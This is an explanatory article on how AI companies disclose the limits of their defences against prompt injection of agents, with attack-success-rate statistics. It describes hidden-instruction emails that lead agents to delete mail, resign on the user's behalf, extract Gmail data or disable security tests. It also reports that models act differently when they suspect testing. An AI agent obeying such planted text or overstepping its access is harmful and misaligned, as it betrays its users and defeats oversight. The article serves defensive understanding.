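# How AI developers publicly disclose the known limits of safeguards against manipulation of AI agents

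## How can an AI agent be manipulated, and what is there to disclose?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to act on a user's behalf, for example by browsing the web, sending email or running code. To do this, it has to read text that strangers wrote, such as web pages, incoming messages and shared files. Anyone who can place text where an agent will read it can try to take control of the agent, and researchers have shown since 2023 that this works on commercial products. The companies that sell agents build safeguards, which are measures that make such manipulation less likely or less harmful, and they publicly acknowledge that these safeguards do not always work. How much they disclose, and where, affects how customers set up their agents and how much the disclosures help attackers.

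### One message in an inbox

Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an AI agent works in a loop. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes this loop as planning, acting, observing the result, adjusting and repeating until the task is done or the agent needs its user. Anthropic lists four components of an agent: the model, a "harness" of instructions and guardrails around it, tools such as an email account or a calendar, and the environment, which determines what files, websites and systems the agent can reach.

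Suppose a user connects an agent of this kind to a mailbox and asks for a summary of the unread mail. One message, from a stranger, looks like a supplier's enquiry. Below the visible text, the sender has added an instruction to find the user's tax return and forward it to an outside address before doing anything else. The instruction is in white letters on a white background, so the user doesn't see it, but the agent still receives it.

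When the agent opens this message, the hidden lines join the user's request in the text the model uses to decide its next step. If the safeguards work, the agent reports an odd enquiry from a supplier, perhaps with a warning, and moves on. If they fail, it finds the tax return, emails it as an attachment, and then returns to the summary, which may look normal. The attacker needed only the user's email address, not a password or access to the user's computer.

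This story combines material from two developers. The stolen tax documents are a hypothetical example in OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about its web browser with a built-in agent. The white text and the bogus supplier come from an Anthropic post about its browser extension, Claude for Chrome. Criminals use similar methods. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the human recipient and the recipient's AI assistant.

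### Injection, direct and indirect, and jailbreaks

The attack on the inbox is a prompt injection, which gets a model to follow instructions that should have no authority over it. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers construct prompt injections, divides what a model reads into the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever built the application), the user's message, and data such as documents, web pages and tool output. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the hostile text into the message, for instance to make a shop's support bot recommend a competitor. In an indirect injection, a third party plants the text in the data, and the user is usually the victim. Indirect injection is the main worry for agents because most of what they do is read other people's text.

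Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, though the press often uses the same name for both. In a jailbreak, the user attacks the model's safety training to obtain content that the developer trained it to refuse. Damianakis and Psounis distinguish the two by whether there is a trusted instruction to override. Someone who gets forbidden content from a model with no application around it has jailbroken the model but has not injected anything. Some attacks do both. A model that refuses every request for a weapon recipe may still obey an email telling it to forward the user's tax return, so a developer's jailbreak figures are poor evidence of how well the model resists instructions hidden in an inbox.

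In September 2022, the programmer Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI then sold to software developers, could be made to abandon a translation task when the sentence it was translating told it to ignore its directions. The next day, Willison (2022), a software developer, named the attack "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Four days later, Willison published *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* and acknowledged not knowing how to stop the attack reliably.

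At that stage, people were mostly attacking models they were typing into directly. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form and demonstrated it on real applications, including code-completion engines and Microsoft's Bing Chat. When a user opened Bing Chat in the sidebar of the Edge browser, it could read the open page, and instructions on that page affected the model even when they were invisible to humans. Greshake and colleagues also foresaw the hijacked email assistant, including a version that spreads like a computer worm by reading a malicious message and sending copies of it to other people.

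Much of that forecast concerned products that barely existed then but exist now. According to a 2026 Menlo report cited in TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, 36% of consumers have given agents access to their email. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections, or about one in 100,000. They also cite a Google measurement in which malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. An agent doing an ordinary task will seldom encounter an injection, but that is less reassuring for email, where the attacker chooses the recipient.

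### Why no safeguard gives a guarantee

Databases once had a weakness that looks much the same. A website that looks up a visitor's name may build its command by pasting the visitor's text into a line of SQL, the language programs use to query databases. If the visitor types a quotation mark and then a command to delete the table of users, the database deletes the table, because nothing in the line marks which part the programmer wrote. Parameterised queries fixed this by sending the command with a placeholder and the visitor's text separately, as a value that the database never executes as a command.

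Language models have no such gap. A model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email may have very different standing, but they reach the model as one sequence and pass through the same layers, as *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains. David C wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, that there are no data or instructions inside the model and "there is only ever 'next token'".

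Developers' documents rank the sources of text by authority, with the system prompt near the top, the user below it, and web pages, emails and tool output at the bottom with no authority. Developers mark each part in the token sequence and train the model to treat it according to its marker. Under this ranking, the hidden lines in the supplier's message should have no authority. But the model's use of the markers is learned behavior, which an attacker can manipulate. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models identify the source of a text more by how it sounds than by its label, so they tend to give a line in an email the user's authority if it sounds like the user. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates labels, delimiters and written warnings as useful engineering that doesn't create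 a hard security boundary.

In 2022 Willison asked for models with separate inputs for instructions and data, like those of a database. One of OpenAI's models already accepted an "instruction" and an "input" as separate parameters, and injections in the input still worked. By April 2023 Willison had added a note to the original post calling the idea extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) compares prompt injection with earlier attacks on systems that mixed commands with data. Non-executable memory was the defence against the buffer overflows of the 1990s, and parameterised queries were the defence against SQL injection, but the paper lists prompt injection as still "open". Prompt injection is difficult to prevent because ordinary language has no grammar that separates a command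 from a description of one, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they occur. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in one space without an enforced separation.

Testing also cannot make a developer certain that a safeguard will hold. Damianakis and Psounis calculate that, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an injected text only 50 tokens long can take (10⁵)⁵⁰ = 10²⁵⁰ forms. Most of those are gibberish. Testing is worthwhile because effective attacks fall into a limited number of recurring strategies, but an attacker can still find a wording that nobody has tried.

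Cleanly separating instructions from data would not prevent all manipulation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that hostile data can do harm even when the agent obeys no outside instruction, because the agent may pass that data to its tools. For example, if an invoice contains a false account number but no commands, an agent that the user has told to pay it will pay the wrong person.

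### The layers of defence

No single measure is enough, so developers combine several. Anthropic divides the risk of deploying an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do. Roughly speaking, training and classifiers reduce the likelihood, while system design and access limits mostly reduce the damage. User confirmations do some of both.

Of the safeguards, training comes closest to addressing the root cause. Anthropic places injections in simulated web content during training and rewards the model when it recognises them and declines to comply. OpenAI has built an automated attacker, a language model that proposes an injection, checks it against a simulation of how the browser agent would respond, revises the text and tries again. The company then trains new versions of the agent on the attacks that got through. A well-trained model in the inbox example has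 a strong tendency to carry on summarising when it reads the hidden lines, but it may still follow them.

A classifier is a separate program that scans incoming content for signs of an attack. Anthropic runs classifiers over all untrusted content that enters the model's context and changes the model's behaviour when they flag something. Detection has two weak points. First, recognising hostile wording does not establish whether the attack controls the response. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* distinguishes the presence of an injection from its success, since an injection may be present and fail, or slip past the detector and succeed. Second, attackers can disguise the wording. Researchers at the security firm Salt Labs emailed hidden instructions to Manus, an AI agent they had connected to a Gmail account. Manus spotted the plain version and stopped. When the researchers obfuscated the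 code, according to TechRadar, Manus executed it and warned its owner afterwards. A fix for that technique followed.

The agent in OpenAI's browser is designed to ask the user before it completes a purchase or sends an email. In the inbox case, this would show the outgoing message and its strange recipient to the user, the one person able to see that something is wrong. The safeguard works only if the user looks at the request. Anthropic reports that users sometimes tune out repeated requests for approval, and its coding tool, Claude Code, can instead show a whole plan for approval at the start. But a plan that the user approves before the agent has opened the mail cannot show what the mail will lead the agent to do.

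The harm a manipulated agent can do also depends on what it can reach. OpenAI advises people to run its browser agent logged out of their accounts whenever the task allows. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate outwards. The inbox agent has all three. If it could not send messages, an attacker would have no easy way to get the tax return out. Meta's "rule of two" turns this idea into a policy that an agent should have at most two of the three properties in any session that runs without human approval. In a 2026 conference talk reported by Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*, Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software-security project OWASP, called both ideas helpful heuristics but warned that researchers have made attacks work with only two of the properties present.

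System design enforces limits in ordinary code outside the model, where no wording can override them. One simple rule, which David C credits to an exchange between Willison and the developer Baibhav Bista, is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. An agent reading a stranger's email would have only the stranger's rights, so it could not open the user's tax folder. Designs like this come closest to a guarantee, though Damianakis and Psounis note that even the strongest cover only certain routes of attack and do not fix the model's underlying confusion. They also make agents less useful, since many people want an agent that can act on the contents of their email.

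Anthropic says its layers of safeguards "are not a guarantee", even together. Each layer has a known limit, meaning a weakness that the developer knows about and has not removed.

### Three things to disclose

A company can disclose the limits of its safeguards in quite different ways. It can admit in general terms that a class of attack remains possible, publish the share of attacks that succeeded in a test, or describe a specific flaw that somebody could use to attack a particular product.

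A general admission that safeguards can fail is the easiest disclosure to make. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and Anthropic wrote in its post on Claude for Chrome, "No browser agent is immune to prompt injection." Attackers learn nothing from either statement, and customers learn only that they should take some care, not how much. Such statements fit naturally in a product's launch post and in its help pages on safe use, but a company can leave them out of the launch post. When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, the launch post mostly left the subject to a July document about an earlier product, as Willison (2025) complained in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*. The company's security chief gave a fuller account on social media shortly afterwards.

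The broadest admissions appear in securities filings, where a company must warn investors of what could go wrong. Anthropic's filing for its stock-market flotation in October 2026 has 93 pages of risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In the filing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warns that it cannot guarantee its safeguards will be adequate and that people may circumvent its classifiers. These warnings are general enough to cover prompt injection and nearly any other way the safeguards could fail.

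Measured rates are more informative but must be interpreted more carefully. Developers usually publish them in the system card, the document that reports a model's tests and known risks at release, though companies often repeat the best figures in launch posts. For the browser extension, Anthropic reported that an automated attacker succeeded in 8.0% of its attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 alone and in 1.4% once the company's newer safeguards were in place. For a later model, Claude Opus 5, the news site The Decoder reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios and a 2.0% attack success rate after 15 attempts in a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan. Quoting the zero without mentioning the 129 scenarios would make a test result look like a guarantee.

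Specific flaws are the most useful limits to know about, but also the most dangerous to publish early. OpenAI described one found by its automated attacker, in which a planted email told the browser agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI published the case after using it to strengthen the agent. Other flaws become public through security advisories, which describe a weakness in a product and what to do about it. Advisories often include a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. EchoLeak, which let an attacker extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the victim clicking anything, is CVE-2025-32711. Outsiders find many such flaws, and many companies pay for reports of them through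 bug bounty programmes. A programme's rules show which manipulations the company will treat as flaws to be fixed and which it regards as limits it has already admitted.

Progress on one kind of disclosure does not necessarily change the others. OpenAI could block the attack that led to the resignation letter and still expect the problem to last for years. A customer who reads that a company has fixed a flaw still does not know how often future attacks will succeed.

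## What have the companies said about the limits of their safeguards?

Between August and December 2025, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta, Google and Perplexity all publicly warned that outsiders could manipulate AI agents. Most were launching or expanding an agent at the time, and they put the warning next to a list of safeguards. The companies described much the same problem, but some were blunter than others, and some left more of the remaining risk to the user. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had softened the wording of their announcements as their test results improved.

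### Launch warnings, August to October 2025

In August 2025 Anthropic began a trial of a browser extension that lets Claude click, type and fill in forms in the user's own browser. It limited the trial to 1,000 subscribers because "some vulnerabilities remain to be fixed" before a general release, according to Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome*. In one of the company's tests, an email that seemed to come from the user's employer asked for messages to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene" and claimed that no further confirmation was necessary. Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. After Anthropic added new safeguards, Claude identified the same email as a likely phishing attempt and deleted nothing. The safeguards roughly halved the attack success rate in the company's main set of tests, but Anthropic wanted the rate "much closer to zero" before widening access.

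At this stage, Anthropic restricted who could use the extension because of the known limit. It asked for testers whose set-ups were not safety-critical or sensitive, blocked the extension from financial sites, and advised against using it for legal or medical matters. Anthropic said it needed outside testers because internal tests cannot reproduce the range of sites people visit and requests they make, and because attackers keep inventing new injections.

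Microsoft followed on 16 October with Copilot Actions, an agent that works with the applications and files on a Windows 11 computer. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) lists data theft and malware installation among the possible results of indirect prompt injection, which the company calls "cross-prompt injection". Microsoft left the feature off by default. When a user turns it on, the agent gets its own Windows account and a separate workspace, with access to a few folders such as Documents and Downloads.

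Just before the rollout to testers, BGR's *Microsoft Issues Warning To Windows 11 Users* quoted the company's advice to enable the feature only "if you understand the security implications". On its support page *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), which it updated in December, Microsoft recommends that people read the information and understand the implications, but no longer makes understanding a condition for enabling the feature.

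Microsoft did not say in either document whether anyone could prevent the attack. Its firmest promise was to defend the boundaries of the workspace under its usual criteria for fixing security flaws, and it made no similar promise about the model. A hijacked agent could therefore do damage by misusing folders the user has opened to it, without crossing any boundary Microsoft has promised to defend. Microsoft nevertheless ended the October post by calling Windows 11 the most secure version of Windows ever built.

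OpenAI launched its Atlas browser the following week. In the launch post, which Willison quotes, the company acknowledged that its efforts "don't eliminate every risk" and told users to monitor the agent. The next day, Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, went further, writing on X that prompt injection "remains a frontier, unsolved security problem" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). He expected attackers to spend significant time and resources on fooling the agent. Their aims could be as minor as swaying its opinion of a product or as serious as stealing passwords.

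Stuckey also described safeguards that depend on the user. Besides recommending logged-out use, Stuckey advised people to keep logged-in mode for narrow tasks on very trusted sites. Stuckey's post also described a "watch mode", in which the agent pauses on a sensitive site if the user leaves the tab. Willison tried this on GitHub and on a bank's website, and both times the agent seemed to keep going after Willison switched to another application. Someone who had read only Stuckey's post would have expected the agent to pause on the bank's website, though one quick trial can't establish how often watch mode fails.

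### Meta's Rule of Two

On 31 October Meta made the broadest claim of any of the companies, calling prompt injection "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs", or large language models. It had no agent to launch in that post. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is design advice for people who build agents, and it applies until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse injections. Until then, Meta proposes that an agent should have no more than two of the following properties in a single session:

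- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as by making a booking or deleting a file. Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant that, like the inbox agent described earlier, has all three properties. Removing any one stops the attack. An assistant that reads only mail from trusted senders never receives the injection. One without access to private data has nothing worth stealing, and one that can write only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft, cannot send the data to the attacker.

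Other examples show how the restrictions limit what agents can do. A travel assistant may read the web and hold the user's personal details, but a person has to confirm each booking. The assistant also may not visit web addresses it composed itself, because an address can carry stolen data. A research assistant may browse the web freely, but only in a browser with none of the user's logins. An internal coding agent can change a company's production systems if developers filter everything it reads according to who wrote it. The restrictions may also change during a session. An agent could begin by browsing the internet without private data, then gain access to internal systems after permanently losing the ability to communicate outwards.

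Meta says that if a task requires all three properties at once, the agent should not work autonomously and needs a person's approval "or another reliable means of validation". Meta admits that this can fail too, since users may confirm a warning without reading it. The rule also does not cover less serious results of an injection, such as false information in the agent's answer.

Meta's approach is useful because it does not depend on the model resisting the attack. It is also demanding, since the rule requires a reliable check on what a browser agent does when it is logged in to the user's accounts. Such an agent reads untrusted pages, has access to private data and can act. It is less clear whether another AI model can provide that check. Meta preferred ordinary software restrictions and human approval, and described oversight by other agents as something to research. Google and Anthropic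 have since put such oversight into products.

### Anthropic, Google and Perplexity at the end of 2025

In November Anthropic opened its Chrome extension to all Max plan subscribers. In the accompanying post, it announced that Claude Opus 4.5 set a new standard for resisting prompt injection, but a few lines later it called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" and considered even a 1% attack success rate a meaningful risk. The statement that no browser agent is immune comes from the same passage, in which Anthropic said it was publishing its results "to demonstrate progress, not to claim the problem is solved". The remaining weaknesses had been a reason to keep the trial small in August, but the company now cited its improvements as a reason to expand, while acknowledging the limits of its safeguards in more general terms than before.

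Anthropic gave two reasons why browser agents are hard to protect. An attacker can plant instructions in any page, advertisement, embedded document or script that the browser loads. The agent can also open addresses, fill in forms and download files, so an attacker who influences it can misuse it in many ways. Anthropic also said that human security researchers are consistently better than automated systems at finding creative attacks. OpenAI's experience a month later provided some evidence against this.

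Google published *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) on 8 December, before releasing agent features in the browser. Parker called indirect prompt injection the primary new threat facing all browsers with agents, and an "open challenge". The Gemini model that plans the agent's next action has to read web pages, which makes it "inherently vulnerable" to the attack. Google trains this planner on known attacks and uses a technique called spotlighting to steer it towards the user's instructions and away from the page's. Several other safeguards exist in case the planner follows the page's instructions anyway.

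One of them is a separate model, the User Alignment Critic. After the planner proposes an action, the critic checks whether it serves the user's stated goal and vetoes it if not. The planner then tries again, and after repeated failures it can hand control back to the user. The critic sees only a summary of the proposed action, not the web page, so an attacker's text cannot reach it directly. The text could still influence the critic indirectly, because the planner that proposes the action has read the page.

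Chrome also restricts where the agent can go. In the full design, a gating function that never sees web content decides which sites the agent may read and on which of those it may also click and type. If a recipe page hijacked the agent during a grocery order, the agent would have no access to the user's email. But Parker acknowledges that Google first built a simpler version, which tracks only the sites where the agent may both read and act. Parker also says that the classifier that checks pages for injections "cannot flag everything". These admissions are more useful than a statement that no system is perfect, because they show a security team which parts of the design are incomplete.

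Perplexity said less about the limits of its Comet browser. In late 2025, when it presented BrowseSafe, a safeguard for browser agents, it described an agent's access to email, banking and business accounts as an "unexplored attack surface", according to The Decoder. "Unexplored" is a weaker admission than "unsolved", because it suggests that nobody had looked yet. But Greshake and colleagues had shown the attack working in a browser sidebar in 2023, and Brave, which makes a rival browser, had found such a flaw in Comet in August 2025.

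Before launching its Comet browser, Perplexity hired the security firm Trail of Bits to test it. The firm found four prompt injection techniques that could extract private information from a user's Gmail, and described the work in *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (February 2026). *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey published the same month, reported that Perplexity had published research on resisting injections but found no safety evaluation of Comet itself.

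### OpenAI's automated attacker and the resignation letter

On 22 December 2025, OpenAI predicted in a post that prompt injection would probably never be fully solved. It had just updated the Atlas agent after an internal automated attacker found a new class of injections, and most of the post explains how this attacker works.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the attacker, a language model that tests its draft attacks on a simulated agent. The model makes many attempts, and rewards for success make it more likely to repeat what worked. After each trial, the simulator returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI does not show that reasoning to outside users, so its attacker learns more from each failure than a criminal could.

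Reinforcement learning suits this job because the attacks that worry OpenAI, such as getting an agent to send an email or make a bank transfer, may take many steps, and whether an attack has worked is clear only at the end. According to OpenAI, most earlier automated testing found simple failures, such as making an agent output a particular phrase or use a single tool by mistake. The new attacker could steer an agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. Some of its strategies had not appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in reports from outsiders. Anthropic may still be right that people are better at creative attacks, since an automated attacker can find attacks people miss without being better overall.

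In the published demonstration, the agent treated the instructions in the planted email as authoritative, sent the resignation letter and never wrote the out-of-office reply. OpenAI advises against broad requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because wide latitude makes it easier for hidden text to influence the agent. The user's request to draft an out-of-office reply was narrow, as OpenAI recommends, but the attack still worked. OpenAI says that specific instructions reduce the risk without eliminating it. It also tells users to check confirmation requests, which its agents are supposed to make before sending an email, but it does not say in its description of the demonstration whether the agent made one.

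Besides training new versions of the agent on successful attacks, OpenAI uses the records of those attacks to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions it places in the model's context. If it sees criminals using a new technique, it can imitate that technique internally and test the agent against it. OpenAI expects these measures to make attacks harder and more expensive, but acknowledges that the nature of prompt injection makes firm guarantees difficult. It expects to work on the problem "for years to come". In the post, OpenAI describes one weakness that it used to strengthen the agent, but does not say how many others the attacker found or how many of its attacks still work on the updated agent.

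### Scams, trends, layers and advice

The companies often explain prompt injection by comparing it with crimes that people already know. Anthropic likened it to phishing in August 2025, and Google wrote of the "social engineering" of agents. OpenAI compared it with online scams when it said that nobody is likely to solve it completely. Stuckey compared it with the computer viruses of the early 2000s. These comparisons give readers a realistic expectation that the risk can be permanent without making a product useless, just as most people still use email even though fraud has never gone away.

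The comparison with scams is less helpful for explaining why the attack works. A person who falls for a scam has usually believed a lie, but an agent may obey an instruction that contains no lie, because the model can't reliably separate a stranger's text from the user's request. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security firm Aikido, similarly told Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, that traditional browsers treat the web as untrusted by default, whereas browsers with agents let content shape their behaviour.

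Prompt injection can also spread more easily than phishing. Two employees may react differently to the same phishing email, but an agent's users mostly share one model, so an injection that works on one user's agent has a good chance of working on many. This centralisation also helps the defence. Willison liked that OpenAI can watch its whole user base for a new attack and respond quickly, though this comes too late for the first victims.

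In both statements, OpenAI said its goal is for people to be able to trust the agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague or friend. Willison objected that a friend who abused their access would face social consequences, while an AI system cannot be held to account. Willison also doubted that the average user ever learned to avoid computer viruses, and saw much more success on phones, where the operating system tightly restricts what software can do. If Willison is right, this history supports hard limits like those Meta and Google describe more than it supports asking users to be careful.

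Companies also report that their safeguards are improving. In November 2025 Anthropic published a chart in which attack success rates fell with its newest model and with improved safeguards. OpenAI wrote in December that its new cycle of finding and fixing attacks was showing "early promise". Such information helps a customer decide whether to upgrade, but it is less useful to someone deciding whether to connect a payroll account, who needs to know how much risk remains. The companies themselves choose the test and the older product used as the baseline.

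A list of layers shows customers where a company expects failures and what might stop them. The best lists, like Google's, separate fixed rules from safeguards that only usually work. Chrome checks addresses against a list of sensitive sites, so an injection cannot stop it from asking for confirmation before the agent opens a listed bank's site. The injection classifier, however, can miss attacks. A list alone cannot show how much protection the layers provide together. If the injections that fool the agent also tend to fool the classifier, the classifier adds less protection than its own test score suggests. A company can find out only by testing the layers together, as Anthropic did for its November chart. Willison worried that talk of "defense in depth" could create a false sense of security when an attacker needs to get through only once.

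The advice to users is the most practical part of these statements, and it also makes users partly responsible for their own protection. OpenAI recommends using logged-out mode, reviewing confirmations carefully and giving the agent specific requests. Anthropic recommended starting with trusted sites. Neither company said how much each precaution reduces the risk. Anthropic's advice is also harder to apply than it sounds, because most people would trust their email provider, but anyone can send them an email. In its December post, OpenAI listed emails, calendar invitations and shared documents among the places where an agent may encounter hostile instructions.

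### The wording in 2026

During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released models that did much better in their tests, and they changed how they wrote about the problem. In a June system card, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. In July, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 5 had improved more on prompt injection than in any other area of agent safety. These statements describe progress, but they don't show whether the company still considered the problem unsolved.

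The clearest change is in the August 2026 announcement of the Chrome extension's general release. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* says that Anthropic's defences "give us the confidence" to release it. No attack had succeeded against the company's newest models in the test it developed for the pilot, so Anthropic replaced that test with a harder one, in which a small share of attacks on one model still succeeded. Anthropic did not repeat the statements that prompt injection is far from solved and that no browser agent is immune, and wrote instead that "prompt injection remains a moving target".

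The extension also now lets Claude act without the user approving each step, provided that a classifier judges the action safe and in line with the request. The user can switch this off. Under Meta's rule, an agent that has the user's logins, reads untrusted pages and can take actions needs reliable supervision. Anthropic now relies on a classifier for much of that supervision.

OpenAI's announcements changed in a similar way. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, covers prompt injection in one sentence, which describes the model as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The overview does not repeat OpenAI's earlier statement that the problem may never be fully solved, although it does admit that the new model's reasoning is harder to monitor. Readers who don't go on to the full system card learn that resistance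 to prompt injection has improved, but not where it still fails.

The word "unsolved" had therefore largely dropped out of these announcements, although neither company claimed in them to have solved the problem. An unsolved problem is one where nobody has a method that reliably prevents the attack. "Moving target" means instead that a company's defenses can work today and fail once attackers adapt. That fairly describes tests in which almost every known attack fails, but it leaves out that new attacks are likely to work because models still take in instructions and data as one sequence.

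Anthropic has given another reason for caution about good test results. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026, expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic said this makes it harder to predict how the models will behave in real use. It was discussing unsafe behaviour in general, but a model that is more careful when it suspects a test could also seem more resistant to injections than it is.

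Companies describe these limits more bluntly in the documents that customers consult when they set up an agent. In *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, a help page, Anthropic says the risk "is not zero" and warns that new attacks may get past its tests and lead to data theft. It tells users that they remain responsible for everything Claude does in the browser, including messages and purchases. Some of the page is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's other statements and its product decisions. Anthropic strongly advises against using the extension with work accounts that hold sensitive company data, but many internal dashboards contain such data, and in the August announcement it promoted the extension for internal dashboards and vendor portals, using the customer's existing logins. It also advises against using the extension to manage financial accounts, although it now lets Claude open financial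 sites with the user's permission, which it did not allow during the pilot.

OpenAI describes the limits of its safeguards most plainly to corporate security teams. Its August 2026 guide, *Agent security in the enterprise*, includes the principle that teams should assume whatever the agent reads is untrusted. The guide also introduces a measure called the "maximum completed effect", the most serious thing an agent can finish before someone or something else has to make a decision. For the agent in the December demonstration, this effect included a resignation.

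In one of the guide's examples, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and text in the code repository tells the agent to install an unapproved software package and switch off a security test. OpenAI writes, "Instructions alone are a weak defense." It recommends repository rules that block both changes, and permissions that let the agent propose a fix but not merge it into the main code. The agent may still waste time or suggest something harmful, but these controls stop the damage before it reaches the live product.

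## How is an attack success rate measured, and what does it mean?

When a company reports that an agent has become harder to manipulate, the evidence is usually an attack success rate, which is the number of attacks that worked divided by the number that testers tried. The rate depends on how the company set up the test. In two system cards that Anthropic published less than six weeks apart in the summer of 2026, the rates for a single model, Claude Opus 5, range from 0% to 90.93%. The tests differed in their tasks, attackers and safeguards, so someone deciding whether to connect an agent to a mailbox needs to know which test is closest to that use.

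### Setting up a test

To measure the inbox attack described earlier, a tester would build an environment, in this case a mock mailbox with some ordinary mail and a tax return in one folder. The tester then gives the agent a harmless task, such as summarising the unread messages. The tester also has to define the attacker's goal precisely enough to check whether it happened, for example "send the tax return to this outside address" rather than "steal private data".

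The tester then decides what the attacker controls. For example, a stranger can write an email to the user but cannot edit the user's request. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a post about an automated attacker, describes environments in which the attacker may control part of a local file, a banner on a web page, the body of an email or the output of a tool. An attacker who controls a whole web page has more room for a convincing story than one who controls only a banner, so two honestly run tests of the same agent can give different rates even if they differ only in what the attacker controls.

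An attack success rate also depends on the number of tries and how success is judged. In Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5, the attacker gets 10 attempts in each browser environment and 200 in each coding or computer-use scenario. A program inside each browser environment checks whether the injected action took place. This works well for clear outcomes, such as whether an email was sent, but less well for outcomes in between. For example, an agent might attach the tax return to a draft and ask the user whether to send it. A strict checker would count that as a failed attack, even though a hurried user might say yes.

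Anthropic chose the browser environments so that the agent always sees the attack. Otherwise, an agent that happened to skip the supplier's email would get credit for resisting it. The rate is therefore the chance that an attack works once the agent has read it. A given user's risk also depends on how often attackers reach that user.

A low attack success rate means little unless the agent still does its work, since an agent that refused to read any mail would never fall for an injection. OpenAI makes the same point in its post, and reports that training its models against injections did not affect their normal capabilities or make them refuse legitimate requests.

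### Attempts, scenarios and repeated tries

Anthropic gives two rates for most of its tests: the per-attempt rate, which is the share of attempts that succeeded, and the per-scenario rate, which is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. In the July browser test, attacks on the older Claude Opus 4.8 without safeguards succeeded in 31.5% of attempts and at least once in 81 of 129 environments (63%). The per-scenario rate rises as the attacker gets more attempts, so it means little unless the company also gives the number of attempts.

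Other tests report the chance of at least one success within a certain number of tries, k. If each try in a scenario has the same independent chance p of working, all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one works with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

The tester calculates this for every scenario and averages the results.

An attack success rate can rise sharply with the number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 included a test in a graphical interface, where the agent looks at a screen and clicks. Without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards.

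The Opus 4.6 figures also show that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Attackers still failed in about a fifth of the scenarios after 200 tries. If every try in every scenario had a 17.8% chance of working, they would have succeeded in about 95% of scenarios within 15 tries and in practically all of them within 200.

The same thing happens at much lower rates. In July, Anthropic reported that a single attempt on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on a benchmark by Gray Swan, and that the chance of a success within 15 attempts was 2.0%. If every scenario were equally hard, the chance within 15 attempts should have been

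1 − (1 − 0.002)^15 = 1 − 0.998^15 ≈ 0.030, or 3.0%.

Rounding explains part of the gap, because 0.2% could be anything from 0.15% to 0.25%, but even 0.15% would give 2.2% over 15 tries. The rest is probably due to uneven difficulty. If 27 of the 28 scenarios were impossible to break and attacks on the other one worked 5.6% of the time, the average for one try would be 5.6% ÷ 28 = 0.2%. Within 15 tries, an attacker would have a 58% chance in the weak scenario and no chance in the others, so the average would be 58% ÷ 28 ≈ 2.1%, close to the reported figure. The real pattern is probably less extreme, but extra tries add less whenever successes cluster in a few scenarios, because a second success in the same scenario doesn't count.

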